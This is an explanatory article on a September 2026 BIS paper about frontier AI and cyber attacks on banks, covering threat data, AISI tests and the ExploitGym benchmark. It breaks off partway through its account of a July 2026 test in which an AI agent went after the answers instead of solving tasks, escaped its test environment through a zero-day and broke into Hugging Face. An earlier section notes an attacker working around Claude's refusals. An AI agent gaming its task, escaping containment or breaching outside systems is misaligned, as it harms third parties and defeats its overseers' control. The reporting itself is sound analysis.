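# The BIS paper of September 2026 on frontier AI cyber threats to finance

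## What the BIS published and the terms needed to read it

On 9 September 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks, published *When machines attack*, a paper of about two dozen pages by Juan Carlos Crisanto, Adrien Currat and Jeffery Yong. It describes how frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, have changed cyber attacks on banks and insurers, and how supervisors, the public authorities that oversee such firms, have responded. The paper was prompted by an announcement on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic presented a model called Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because it considered the model too capable. Most of the official statements that the paper collects are reactions to that announcement.

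The three authors wrote for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the BIS that helps supervisors do their work. The paper is number 28 in the FSI's Occasional Papers series, and Fernando Restoy, the FSI's chair, authorised its publication. The views are the authors' own and, as a notice on the paper states, may not be those of the BIS, its member central banks or the standard-setting bodies in Basel. The paper is not binding on banks or supervisors, but supervisors do read such papers. Ten weeks after publication, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand cited it in its regular report on financial stability, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026).

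Crisanto and colleagues conclude that frontier AI models can find serious software flaws and develop ways to exploit them with little human help, so firms have less time to repair flaws and break-ins become more likely. Banks and insurers also rely on the same cloud companies, software makers and AI developers, so trouble at one provider, or a government's decision about it, can affect many firms in many countries. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first and investigate intrusions faster. Authorities had mostly left their rules unchanged, and supervisors were pressing firms to meet existing cyber risk requirements faster rather than writing separate rules for AI. Crisanto and colleagues do want some additions where firms use AI systems that act by themselves, such as activity logs, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop the system.

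### The international bodies

Several international organisations appear in the FSI paper, and their names and abbreviations are easy to mix up.

- The BIS gives central banks a forum for cooperation, does research for them and acts as their bank.
- The FSI dates from 1998, and its job, as BIS's *About the FSI* describes it, is to help supervisors around the world put global standards into practice. It does much of this through courses and meetings. One on AI and cyber resilience in the financial sector was on its calendar for the week after the paper came out.
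- In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), central banks and bank supervisors agree on minimum standards for keeping banks sound. Under the BCBS's *Charter* its decisions have no legal force, and each member has to carry the standards into its own country's rules.
- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks at the financial system as a whole and brings finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and four other financial centres to one table. The FSB describes its policies, too, as not legally binding.
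- Insurance has its own standard setter, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from over 200 jurisdictions, according to IAIS's *What we do*.
- The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, or CPMI, sets standards for the systems that carry payments and settle trades.
- Securities regulators meet in the International Organization of Securities Commissions. IOSCO sets the standards for financial markets, and its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets.

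This occasional paper by three FSI authors is not a Basel standard, and even a Basel standard binds a bank only once a national authority has adopted it. The paper can be mistaken for a Basel ruling because the BIS and the Basel Committee run the FSI jointly, and the BIS also supplies the Committee's secretariat.

The FSI paper's advice to supervisors is essentially to use guidance that these bodies have already written. An annex sets guidance from the FSB, the Basel Committee and the IAIS side by side, under headings that run from governance to recovery after an attack. The main text adds guidance on cyber resilience that the CPMI and IOSCO issued jointly in 2016.

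### What the authors worked from

Crisanto and colleagues organised what others had published and collected no new data from banks. For the models' abilities, they relied mainly on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and on a research benchmark. For actual attacks, they used reports by security firms and AI companies, including accounts by OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face of a break-in in July 2026. They filled some of the gaps with newspaper articles. The paper covers models from spring and early summer 2026, and its timeline of releases stops on 1 July.

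A drawback of this approach is that some of the facts come from companies with a stake in them. Anthropic itself supplied the count of flaws that Mythos Preview found. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against attacks, forecasts that the next six months will bring more newly found flaws than the past 30 years.

The paper's table of official responses covers 11 jurisdictions: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Spain have their own rows although both belong to the EU, so there is some overlap. The entries differ a good deal in weight. Hong Kong's row lists a supervisory circular to banks and a new task force, while the United States' row lists only a speech and a statement to Congress, both by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. A bank would treat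 a circular from its supervisor rather differently from a speech, although both can fairly be called "policy responses".

Bowman also sits on the FSI's advisory board, as do senior figures from the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and the South African Reserve Bank, all of which appear in the table. This is not improper, since the FSI exists to advise such authorities. But the table describes what they did without evaluating it. It can show that supervisors in different places asked for much the same things, but these sources do not show whether any bank then repaired its software faster.

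On 20 July, seven weeks before the FSI paper, the BIS published another paper on the same subject, *A Mythos moment?*, as BIS Bulletin No 129 (here the July Bulletin). In it, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) used their own calculations to examine whether cheaper attacks shift the balance towards attackers. The July Bulletin belongs to a different series from the FSI paper and shares no authors with it, but the FSI paper uses its estimate of the cost of an attack. The two are easily confused because "BIS study", the label Risk.net used for the July Bulletin in the headline of its article *Frontier AI poses new cyber risks*, could describe either. Any mention of a BIS study of AI and cyber risk from late July or August 2026 must refer to the July Bulletin, because the FSI paper had not yet been published.

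### A flaw in the payroll program

An invented case can illustrate most of the cyber vocabulary. A mid-sized bank lets its business customers submit payroll files through a program it bought from a small software company. Forty other banks use the same program. A mistake in the code would let an outsider read the files without a password. A weakness like this, whether in the software or in how it is set up, is called a vulnerability. This one has been there for six years. It is also a zero-day as long as neither the software company nor the public knows about it.

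An engineer at the software company notices the mistake, and the company releases a correction, called a patch, with a short notice of what it repairs. The bank then has to install the patch, which is called patching. Staff have to test the change first, and the payroll service is offline while they install it.

Criminals also read such notices. They learn from this one that older copies of the program have a vulnerability, and they start building an exploit, a working means of using that vulnerability to cause harm. If they finish it the following Monday, the six days between the notice and the exploit are the remediation window, the time defenders have to fix the vulnerability before attackers use it.

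If the bank patches its payroll program on Thursday, it will be in time to keep the intruders out. If it waits until the last weekend of the month, when it makes all its software changes, it will be too late, because the intruders come in through the program on Monday. The way intruders first get into a network is called initial access, and stolen passwords are another common route. Once inside, they look for a way to reach more valuable systems. The time they take to move from the first system to others is the breakout time, and the bank's security staff have about that long to notice the intruders and shut them out before the damage spreads.

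Now suppose that an AI model builds the exploit in an afternoon. The window closes on Tuesday evening, and the bank that patched on Thursday is also too late, even though it worked as fast as before. This is the main danger the FSI paper describes. The danger is greater if criminals find the mistake before the engineer does, because there is no patch to install. The bank then has to get salaries paid while it repairs the damage, and the general term for being able to do this is operational resilience. The software company could, however, have used the same AI model to check its own code a month earlier and released the patch before any criminal went looking.

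The other forty banks all have the same security hole on the same day. The danger that many firms fail together because they depend on one provider is called concentration risk. The bank faces a political version of this risk if its security staff come to depend on an AI model from abroad, because a foreign government can order the developer to cut off foreign customers. The FSI paper uses the Australian banking supervisor's term for this, sovereign access risk.

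An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out a multi-step task by itself. Testers can try an agent on a cyber range, a simulated network where it can carry out long attacks without doing harm. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers set by training. The developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards or see what people do with it. Crisanto and colleagues call such models "open source".

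### How the press presented it

The paper was one of several official warnings published around the same time. Nine days earlier, the FSB had published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that addressed the same danger. Martin (2026) took the headline *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* from that letter.

Headlines about the FSI paper focused on the speed of attacks, saying that banks have "minutes, not weeks". The phrase is based on the paper's statement that the window between discovery and exploitation of a vulnerability "has narrowed from weeks to minutes". In November, a News Wire article was still quoting that statement and attributing it to a BIS paper. The BIS did publish the paper, but it has not adopted the claim. The article also quoted the paper's calmer conclusion that frontier AI "does not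 fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience".

The headline differs slightly from what Crisanto and colleagues wrote, which concerns the time between somebody's discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. In the payroll case, that period began when the engineer noticed the mistake, but the bank could do nothing about it until the patch came out on the Tuesday. How long the bank then has depends on how quickly criminals learn of the flaw and whether they choose to attack this particular bank. It might be minutes, but Crisanto and colleagues speak of hours in their closing section. They also cite guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British group of financial firms and authorities, which expects the time for repairs to shrink from weeks to days and only in some cases to hours. The footnote to their sentence about "minutes" leads to an argument for faster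 patching rather than a measurement.

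## How attackers used AI before April 2026

Criminals and spies were using AI well before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, mostly to do familiar things faster or with less skill. The FSI paper's evidence for this period comes from four companies, and little of it concerns banks specifically. Anthropic studied accounts it had banned, Gambit Security reconstructed a break-in at Mexican government agencies, and CrowdStrike and Verizon published yearly figures on attacks in general.

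### What banned users asked Claude to do

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders had used publicly available versions of Claude. Guru and colleagues classified the account holders' activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation.

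The catalogue has two levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is a stage of an attack, defined by the attacker's goal at that point, and a technique is one way of achieving that goal. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is a technique for doing so. In the payroll case, moving from the flawed program to the bank's more valuable systems would be the tactic called lateral movement.

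Anthropic wrote up a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques in it and matched them to the catalogue. The result was 13,873 recorded actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The annex of *When machines attack* gives the share of actions that fell into each stage:

| Stage | What the attacker is trying to do | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | 7.84% |
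| Resource development | Prepare tools and infrastructure | 13.27% |
| Initial access | Get into the network | 7.42% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 8.7% |
| Persistence | Keep access once inside | 6.38% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | 2.36% |
| Defence evasion ("defence impairment" in the FSI paper) | Avoid or disable security controls | 16.17% |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords | 6.03% |
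| Discovery | Learn how the network is built | 7.27% |
| Lateral movement | Move to other systems | 0.7% |
| Collection | Gather data worth taking | 9.45% |
| Command and control | Direct the systems already taken over | 8.86% |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 2.78% |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data | 2.78% |

The shares of attackers are quite different from these shares of actions. Defence evasion makes up about a sixth of the actions, but 84.4% of the account holders did some of it. Lateral movement makes up only about a hundred actions, by 54 account holders.

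The FSI paper calls the largest category "defence impairment", which is a little misleading. The term suggests sabotage of security tools, and the annex describes the category that way. Guru and colleagues call it "defense evasion", which also includes ways of hiding. Of the account holders, 64.7% wanted help disguising files or code, and 54.9% wanted help weakening a target's defences.

The most common request was for programming. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware, or harmful software. Far fewer used it to make decisions once they were inside a network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers relied on AI mainly in the early stages, although the account holders the researchers rated most dangerous also used it for hands-on work later.

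In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign that did not fit this pattern. Attackers had set up Claude Code, its programming tool, as an AI agent and used it against government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent carried out much of the operation itself, from reconnaissance to choosing which data to take, and people stepped in at a few key moments. The attackers used 30 techniques, against a median of 16 in the study. Dozens of accounts rated medium risk used a similar number, yet this campaign received the highest possible score. ATT&CK has entries for the individual techniques but none for an AI agent that strings them together, so a table of stages leaves out the part of the campaign that worried Anthropic most. The FSI paper makes the same criticism of ATT&CK.

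### How much riskier the banned accounts became

Crisanto and colleagues also cite a rise in the share of medium- or high-risk accounts, from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI has made sophisticated attacks easier to launch.

The ratings come from a 0-to-100 score that Anthropic devised. It adds points for the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security specialists often multiply such factors instead, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Because Anthropic adds them, somebody who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. This is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it also means, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

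They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, a caveat the FSI paper leaves out. If Anthropic became better at spotting dangerous users during the year, the share of dangerous users among those it banned would go up even if attackers had not changed.

The 56% rated "medium or high" seem to be nearly all medium. Anthropic supplied an earlier cut of its data, covering 793 attackers, for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), and fewer than 1% of them were rated high or critical. The two publications may not have used identical ratings, but Guru and colleagues also describe a shift from a mostly low-risk group to a mostly medium-risk one.

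The account holders' activities changed less than their scores. Between the first and second halves of the year, techniques for finding user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while tool development fell 12%. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift". The split between early and late stages stayed much the same all year.

The sample covers only accounts that Anthropic banned, so it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic failed to catch and those who used only a rival's model or ran an open-weight model themselves. If skilled attackers are harder to catch, the sample will over-represent careless ones. Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a full count of Anthropic's bans. They had no comparison group of attackers working without AI, and readers cannot work out from their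 data what proportion of all attacks involved it. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude for, but not always what happened as a result. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or get into a network, has a low share in the data, but according to a note in the FSI paper's annex, this does not mean that attackers rarely use AI for it.

Verizon used its share of the data to check whether AI was giving attackers methods they had rarely used before. For each technique that someone had asked Claude for help with, its analysts counted the known malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most people were asking for help with techniques that other criminals had used many times and that defenders knew how to detect.

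Verizon also compared attackers' use of AI with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the first step in 16% of actual breaches, a share that had barely changed for several years. AI may have improved the grammar of the messages without making many more people fall for them, at least in attacks on organisations. Verizon does not measure fraud against individuals. Its analysts warned that their assessment might be out of date by the time they published it.

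### The breach in Mexico

The FSI paper's one detailed case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated a series of break-ins between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Gambit, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million individuals. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million cannot be a count of living residents. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's wording, "195 million identities and detailed tax records", and lists 15.5 million vehicle registrations as well.

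Accounts of the attack differ in some details. Gambit published a first description in February and a technical report in April, and Crisanto and colleagues use the April report. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, which follows the February description, counts ten agencies and a financial institution. The FSI paper counts nine agencies and no financial institution, without mentioning the difference. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group rather than one person.

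The attacker used two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Security Affairs reports that the attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data. The models turned raw information from hundreds of servers into something one person could act on, which would normally take a team of analysts. They also helped the attacker understand unfamiliar systems, identify the valuable ones and prepare exploits for them in hours rather than days or weeks. A Gambit executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* described thousands of AI-written reports specifying which internal targets to attack next.

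The attacker still did much of the work, breaking into several of the agencies by hand and directing the campaign throughout. Across sessions, Claude repeatedly questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and refused some requests, including requests to write certain tools. The attacker found ways around the refusals, though each one took some effort. Anthropic later investigated and banned the accounts involved.

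After describing the Mexican case, Crisanto and colleagues write that, "more broadly", Claude Code executed an estimated 75% of "the remote hack activity", and that a basic subscription costs around $20 a month. The 75% is almost certainly Claude Code's share of the remote activity in the Mexican breach rather than in hacking generally, because the source they give is Gambit's report on that breach, the only work by Gambit in their references. The figure also does not mean that AI was responsible for three quarters of the break-ins or of the stolen data, since a tool that issues commands quickly will account for a large share of the activity even where a person made the decisive step.

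Gambit has a commercial interest in the story. It was founded in 2024 and had announced $61 million in funding the week before the news came out. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, later described related activity up to June 2026. According to its summary of reports by Gambit and another firm, the attackers used the models to troubleshoot problems. The FSI paper describes a larger role, calling the models "core operational tools", though both descriptions can be true of different parts of the work.

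The attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws, many of which ordinary precautions could have dealt with. The FSI paper lists patching, regular changes of passwords and keys, dividing a network into separate parts, and software that watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour. AI let one person get through more neglected systems in a few weeks and left the agencies less time to notice. A bank with the same weaknesses would need the same precautions, but more urgently.

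### What CrowdStrike's percentages count

A single campaign doesn't show how common such attacks were, so Crisanto and colleagues also cite CrowdStrike, writing that "AI-enabled attacks increased by 89%" in 2025.

CrowdStrike (2026) instead reported 89% more attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries" than in 2024, which counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in each attack. Suppose a criminal group carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used AI to write the emails for ten of them. Its attacks would have risen by 89%, but this would not show that AI-enabled attacks had. CrowdStrike also doesn't say in its summary whether it followed the same groups through both years. If it added groups as they took up AI, the total would grow even if no group became more active. CrowdStrike gives the percentage without the number of attacks it is based on.

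The groups that used AI seem to have used it much as the banned Claude users did. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), attackers used it to "accelerate, optimize, and troubleshoot" the techniques they already had. One of the report's examples is Russian espionage software that queried a language model while running. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers found this software not meaningfully more effective than the traditional kind.

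The other figure that the FSI paper takes from CrowdStrike is the average breakout time, which was 29 minutes in 2025, "a 65% increase in speed". CrowdStrike (2025) had given 48 minutes the year before. The time fell by 40%, so intruders were moving about 65% faster (48 divided by 29 is about 1.66).

The loss of 19 minutes is serious for the staff who have to catch an intruder, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to AI. The average covers intrusions by criminals in general, whether or not they used AI. CrowdStrike also reports that 82% of the intrusions it detected in 2025 involved no malware. The figure a year earlier was 79%, although CrowdStrike then described it as a share of attacks to gain initial access. Many intruders logged in with valid passwords or came through connections that the victim trusted, and somebody with a working login can move quickly without AI.

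CrowdStrike's press release with these figures ends with an invitation to try its security software for free. The figures may still be right, and few others see as many intrusions, but the company's summaries are not always careful. The press release stated that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before the public knew of them. In an article on CrowdStrike's website the same day, 42% was instead the increase in the number of zero-days that attackers had exploited. The FSI paper uses neither claim.

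### More flaws than anyone could patch

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, bases its yearly report on a broader set of anonymised cases, drawn from almost a hundred contributors including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party.

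Attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches the report analysed for method of entry, up from 20% the year before. The share that began with stolen passwords or other login details fell from 22% to 13%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen login details.

Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in how Verizon counts breaches. It added a category for cases where the attacker talks somebody into helping, for instance by phoning a help desk with an invented story. Some of these would previously have counted as stolen credentials, and by the old method the figure would have been 16%. These figures also cover only the first step of a breach. Attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than they exploited vulnerabilities, so a bank would be making a mistake if it moved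 its security budget from passwords to patching because of the headline figure.

The gap is also much smaller in finance. In the 1,300 breaches at financial and insurance firms, Verizon puts vulnerabilities at 22%, phishing at 20% and stolen credentials at 15%. It cautions that differences between industries can reflect reporting rules and sample size. Still, these numbers seem more useful for a paper about banks and insurers.

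CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Verizon reported that, across more than 13,000 organisations, 26% of the listed vulnerabilities on their systems had been fully patched, down from 38%. Another 16% had not been patched at all, and the rest had been patched on only some of the affected machines. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

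Organisations were falling behind even though they were doing more. The median organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11 the year before. One of Verizon's partners, which scans systems for flaws, found that organisations made 30% more repairs than in 2024 before a vulnerability reached the list. The same partner's data suggest a limit to how quickly organisations can make repairs. In each of the four years studied, 60% to 70% of listed vulnerabilities were still open a week after detection, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. If criminals need only days to build an exploit, most organisations are already too slow, even before a new model shortens that time further.

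The breaches in Verizon's report took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and its figures on repairs run to the end of 2025. Software flaws had therefore overtaken stolen passwords as a way in, and repairs had slowed, months before Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Verizon pointed out in its press release of 19 May, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that its data predate the latest frontier models. The abstract of *When machines attack* nonetheless puts the rise of unpatched software as a way in and the effects of frontier models into one sentence, as if the models had caused the rise.

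## What tests and a July break-in showed about the new models

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April 2026, were too new to appear in these yearly figures. Crisanto and colleagues therefore judge them mainly by tests, many run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and by a real break-in in July that began as a test. The tests differ a lot in what the model has to do and how much help it gets at the start, so the scores mean little without a description of the task.

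### Tasks that test one skill

AISI's basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag task. The testers set up a program or small system with a weakness in it and hide a piece of text, called the flag, where only an intruder could read it. A model passes if it finds the weakness and returns the flag. Each task tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by difficulty, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later the best models were passing most expert-level tasks. The FSI paper gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

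The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* treats the two models as roughly equal, which seems right. GPT-5.5 scored higher in the figures above, but AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, and the gap between Mythos Preview's two results is larger than the gap between the two models. The FSI paper does not explain Mythos Preview's lower result, which may reflect a different version of the model or a change in the tasks.

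*AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished a difficult reverse-engineering task in just over ten minutes, while human experts had needed hours. The Decoder also reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, developers would find it hard to improve a model's programming without also making it better at cyberattacks.

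### Two simulated networks

An attack on a company takes many steps across several machines, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI built two cyber ranges to test for this. In "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, collecting passwords as it goes, to take data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven larger steps. The model must get from an ordinary office network into the controls of a simulated power plant and disrupt the cooling, which would take an expert around 15 hours.

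In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI counted an average of 22 completed steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is not much evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, the figures given in the FSI paper. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A bank or supervisor may therefore be relying on published test results for an older version of a product with the same name.

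OpenAI's model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. An earlier AISI test of GPT-5.5 had produced two successes in ten. Sources differ on which model was used in the later test. The FSI paper names GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for selected security users, while the July Bulletin and AISI's own text name GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* labels the curve in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the name in the FSI paper may have come from the chart. AISI's text is probably more reliable, but the label leaves some doubt. The difference matters little, because OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be substantially more capable than GPT-5.5, only more willing to help with legitimate security work.

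Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result, three successes against none, has the same weakness. The attempts do show that both companies' models could sometimes complete a long attack without help.

The ranges were easier to attack than a real company. They had no active defenders, and a model could set off alarms without consequences, whereas staff at a bank might catch an intruder within the 29-minute average breakout time. The networks also had fewer machines, users and files than a real one, and the model started with access to the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say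 whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Crisanto and colleagues repeat this caution.

AISI capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker willing to pay for more computing might have got further.

### How quickly the models were improving

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving. It rates each of its single-skill tasks by the time a human expert would need, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that limit was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the limit was doubling every eight months among the best models. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

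The growth over a year is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into twelve months:

- With a doubling every 8 months, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.
- With a doubling every 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

If the best model can manage tasks of 16 minutes, its successors a year later would manage tasks of about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

The exact doubling time is uncertain because AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. But leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI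 offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%, so the two cyber estimates are not directly comparable.

The February estimate was already out of date when the FSI paper cited it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since done much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could barely measure its ability. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether these results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

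AISI's estimate doesn't quite support Crisanto and colleagues' conclusion that defenders will have less time if the time it takes to complete difficult cyber tasks keeps dropping. The estimate measures how many hours a human would need for the tasks a model can complete, not how fast the model completes them. A more capable model may well be faster too, as the ten-minute example suggests. But a doubling of task length every 4.7 months does not mean that a bank's remediation window halves every 4.7 months.

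### The flaws that Anthropic counted

Tests on prepared systems cannot measure how many unknown flaws a model would find in software that people use. The FSI paper relies on Anthropic and the organisations it allowed to use Mythos Preview for evidence of this. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used the model to find around 2,000 bugs, about 400 of which were of high or critical severity.

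The paper also puts two of Anthropic's figures side by side, although they come from different months. In April, Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, which limited what it could publish about them. In May, it reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Neither report supports combining the figures to conclude that some 9,900 serious flaws were open to attack. The April percentage covers only what Anthropic had found by then, and software makers had probably had little time to respond. The May total includes later finds and counts only serious vulnerabilities.

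The counts also don't show how many of the flaws were in software that banks use or how many an attacker could have exploited in practice. Consistent with the counts, software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. At least in those months, the new models seem to have helped people repairing software more visibly than people attacking it.

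### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Crisanto and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.6 could already find zero-days. They think the bigger change is that Mythos Preview is much better at turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. As evidence, they cite *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from 898 vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 520 come from 161 widely used programs and code libraries, 185 from the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

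Wang and colleagues gave the agents the software's source code, a copy to attack, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. The agents therefore did not have to find these flaws themselves. In the payroll case, a criminal with the same help would have the program, an account of the mistake and a file that makes the program misbehave, but would still have to work out how to use the flaw to do harm. ExploitGym therefore tests the work that attackers do during the remediation window, the work most relevant to the FSI paper's argument.

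Each agent had one attempt of two hours per vulnerability. It succeeded if it managed to run code that it had no permission to run, and if another AI agent, acting as judge, confirmed that it had used the assigned flaw. The FSI paper's table gives the successes of five models with the usual software defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attempts with those defences on:

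| Model | Successes, defences off | Share of 898 | Successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1% | 0 |

The last column matters more to a bank because it shows results against common defences that real attackers have to get past. With these defences on, Mythos Preview's share falls from 17% to 5%. Crisanto and colleagues omit the lower figure, and their statement that frontier models can exploit "a significant fraction" of real-world vulnerabilities is rather strong for a 5% share.

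The benchmark still supports their main point. Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and with the defences on, Opus 4.6 did not succeed at all. The results may understate what the strongest models could do. Mythos Preview ran malicious code in 226 cases and GPT-5.5 in 210, but Wang and colleagues did not count the many cases in which the agent used a different flaw from the assigned one, though either flaw would serve a real attacker. Mythos Preview also kept finding more exploits when the researchers gave it six hours instead of two. A score of 100% may be unattainable, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

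Claude Opus 4.7, which the FSI paper's table omits, produced seven exploits, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. It often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ some of the benchmark's authors, although the university researchers designed the tests. Two AI judges assessed each success for most models, but only Anthropic's Claude Code assessed those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. When people checked a sample of 58 cases, they found that Claude Code had made two errors, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Such errors could have added a few successes to Mythos Preview's total, but not enough to change the overall result.

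Wang and colleagues ran the tests with the developers' safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. With OpenAI's usual filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. So the table does not show what a criminal could get from an ordinary subscription, although the Mexican case showed that safeguards can fail against a persistent attacker.

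### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test based on ExploitGym led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The FSI paper, which draws on both companies' accounts, describes an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had told the agent to solve the benchmark's tasks, but it tried to get the solutions instead. It used a zero-day in one of OpenAI's internal services to escape its closed test environment and reach the internet. It inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, then broke into the company's live systems using stolen login details and other vulnerabilities.

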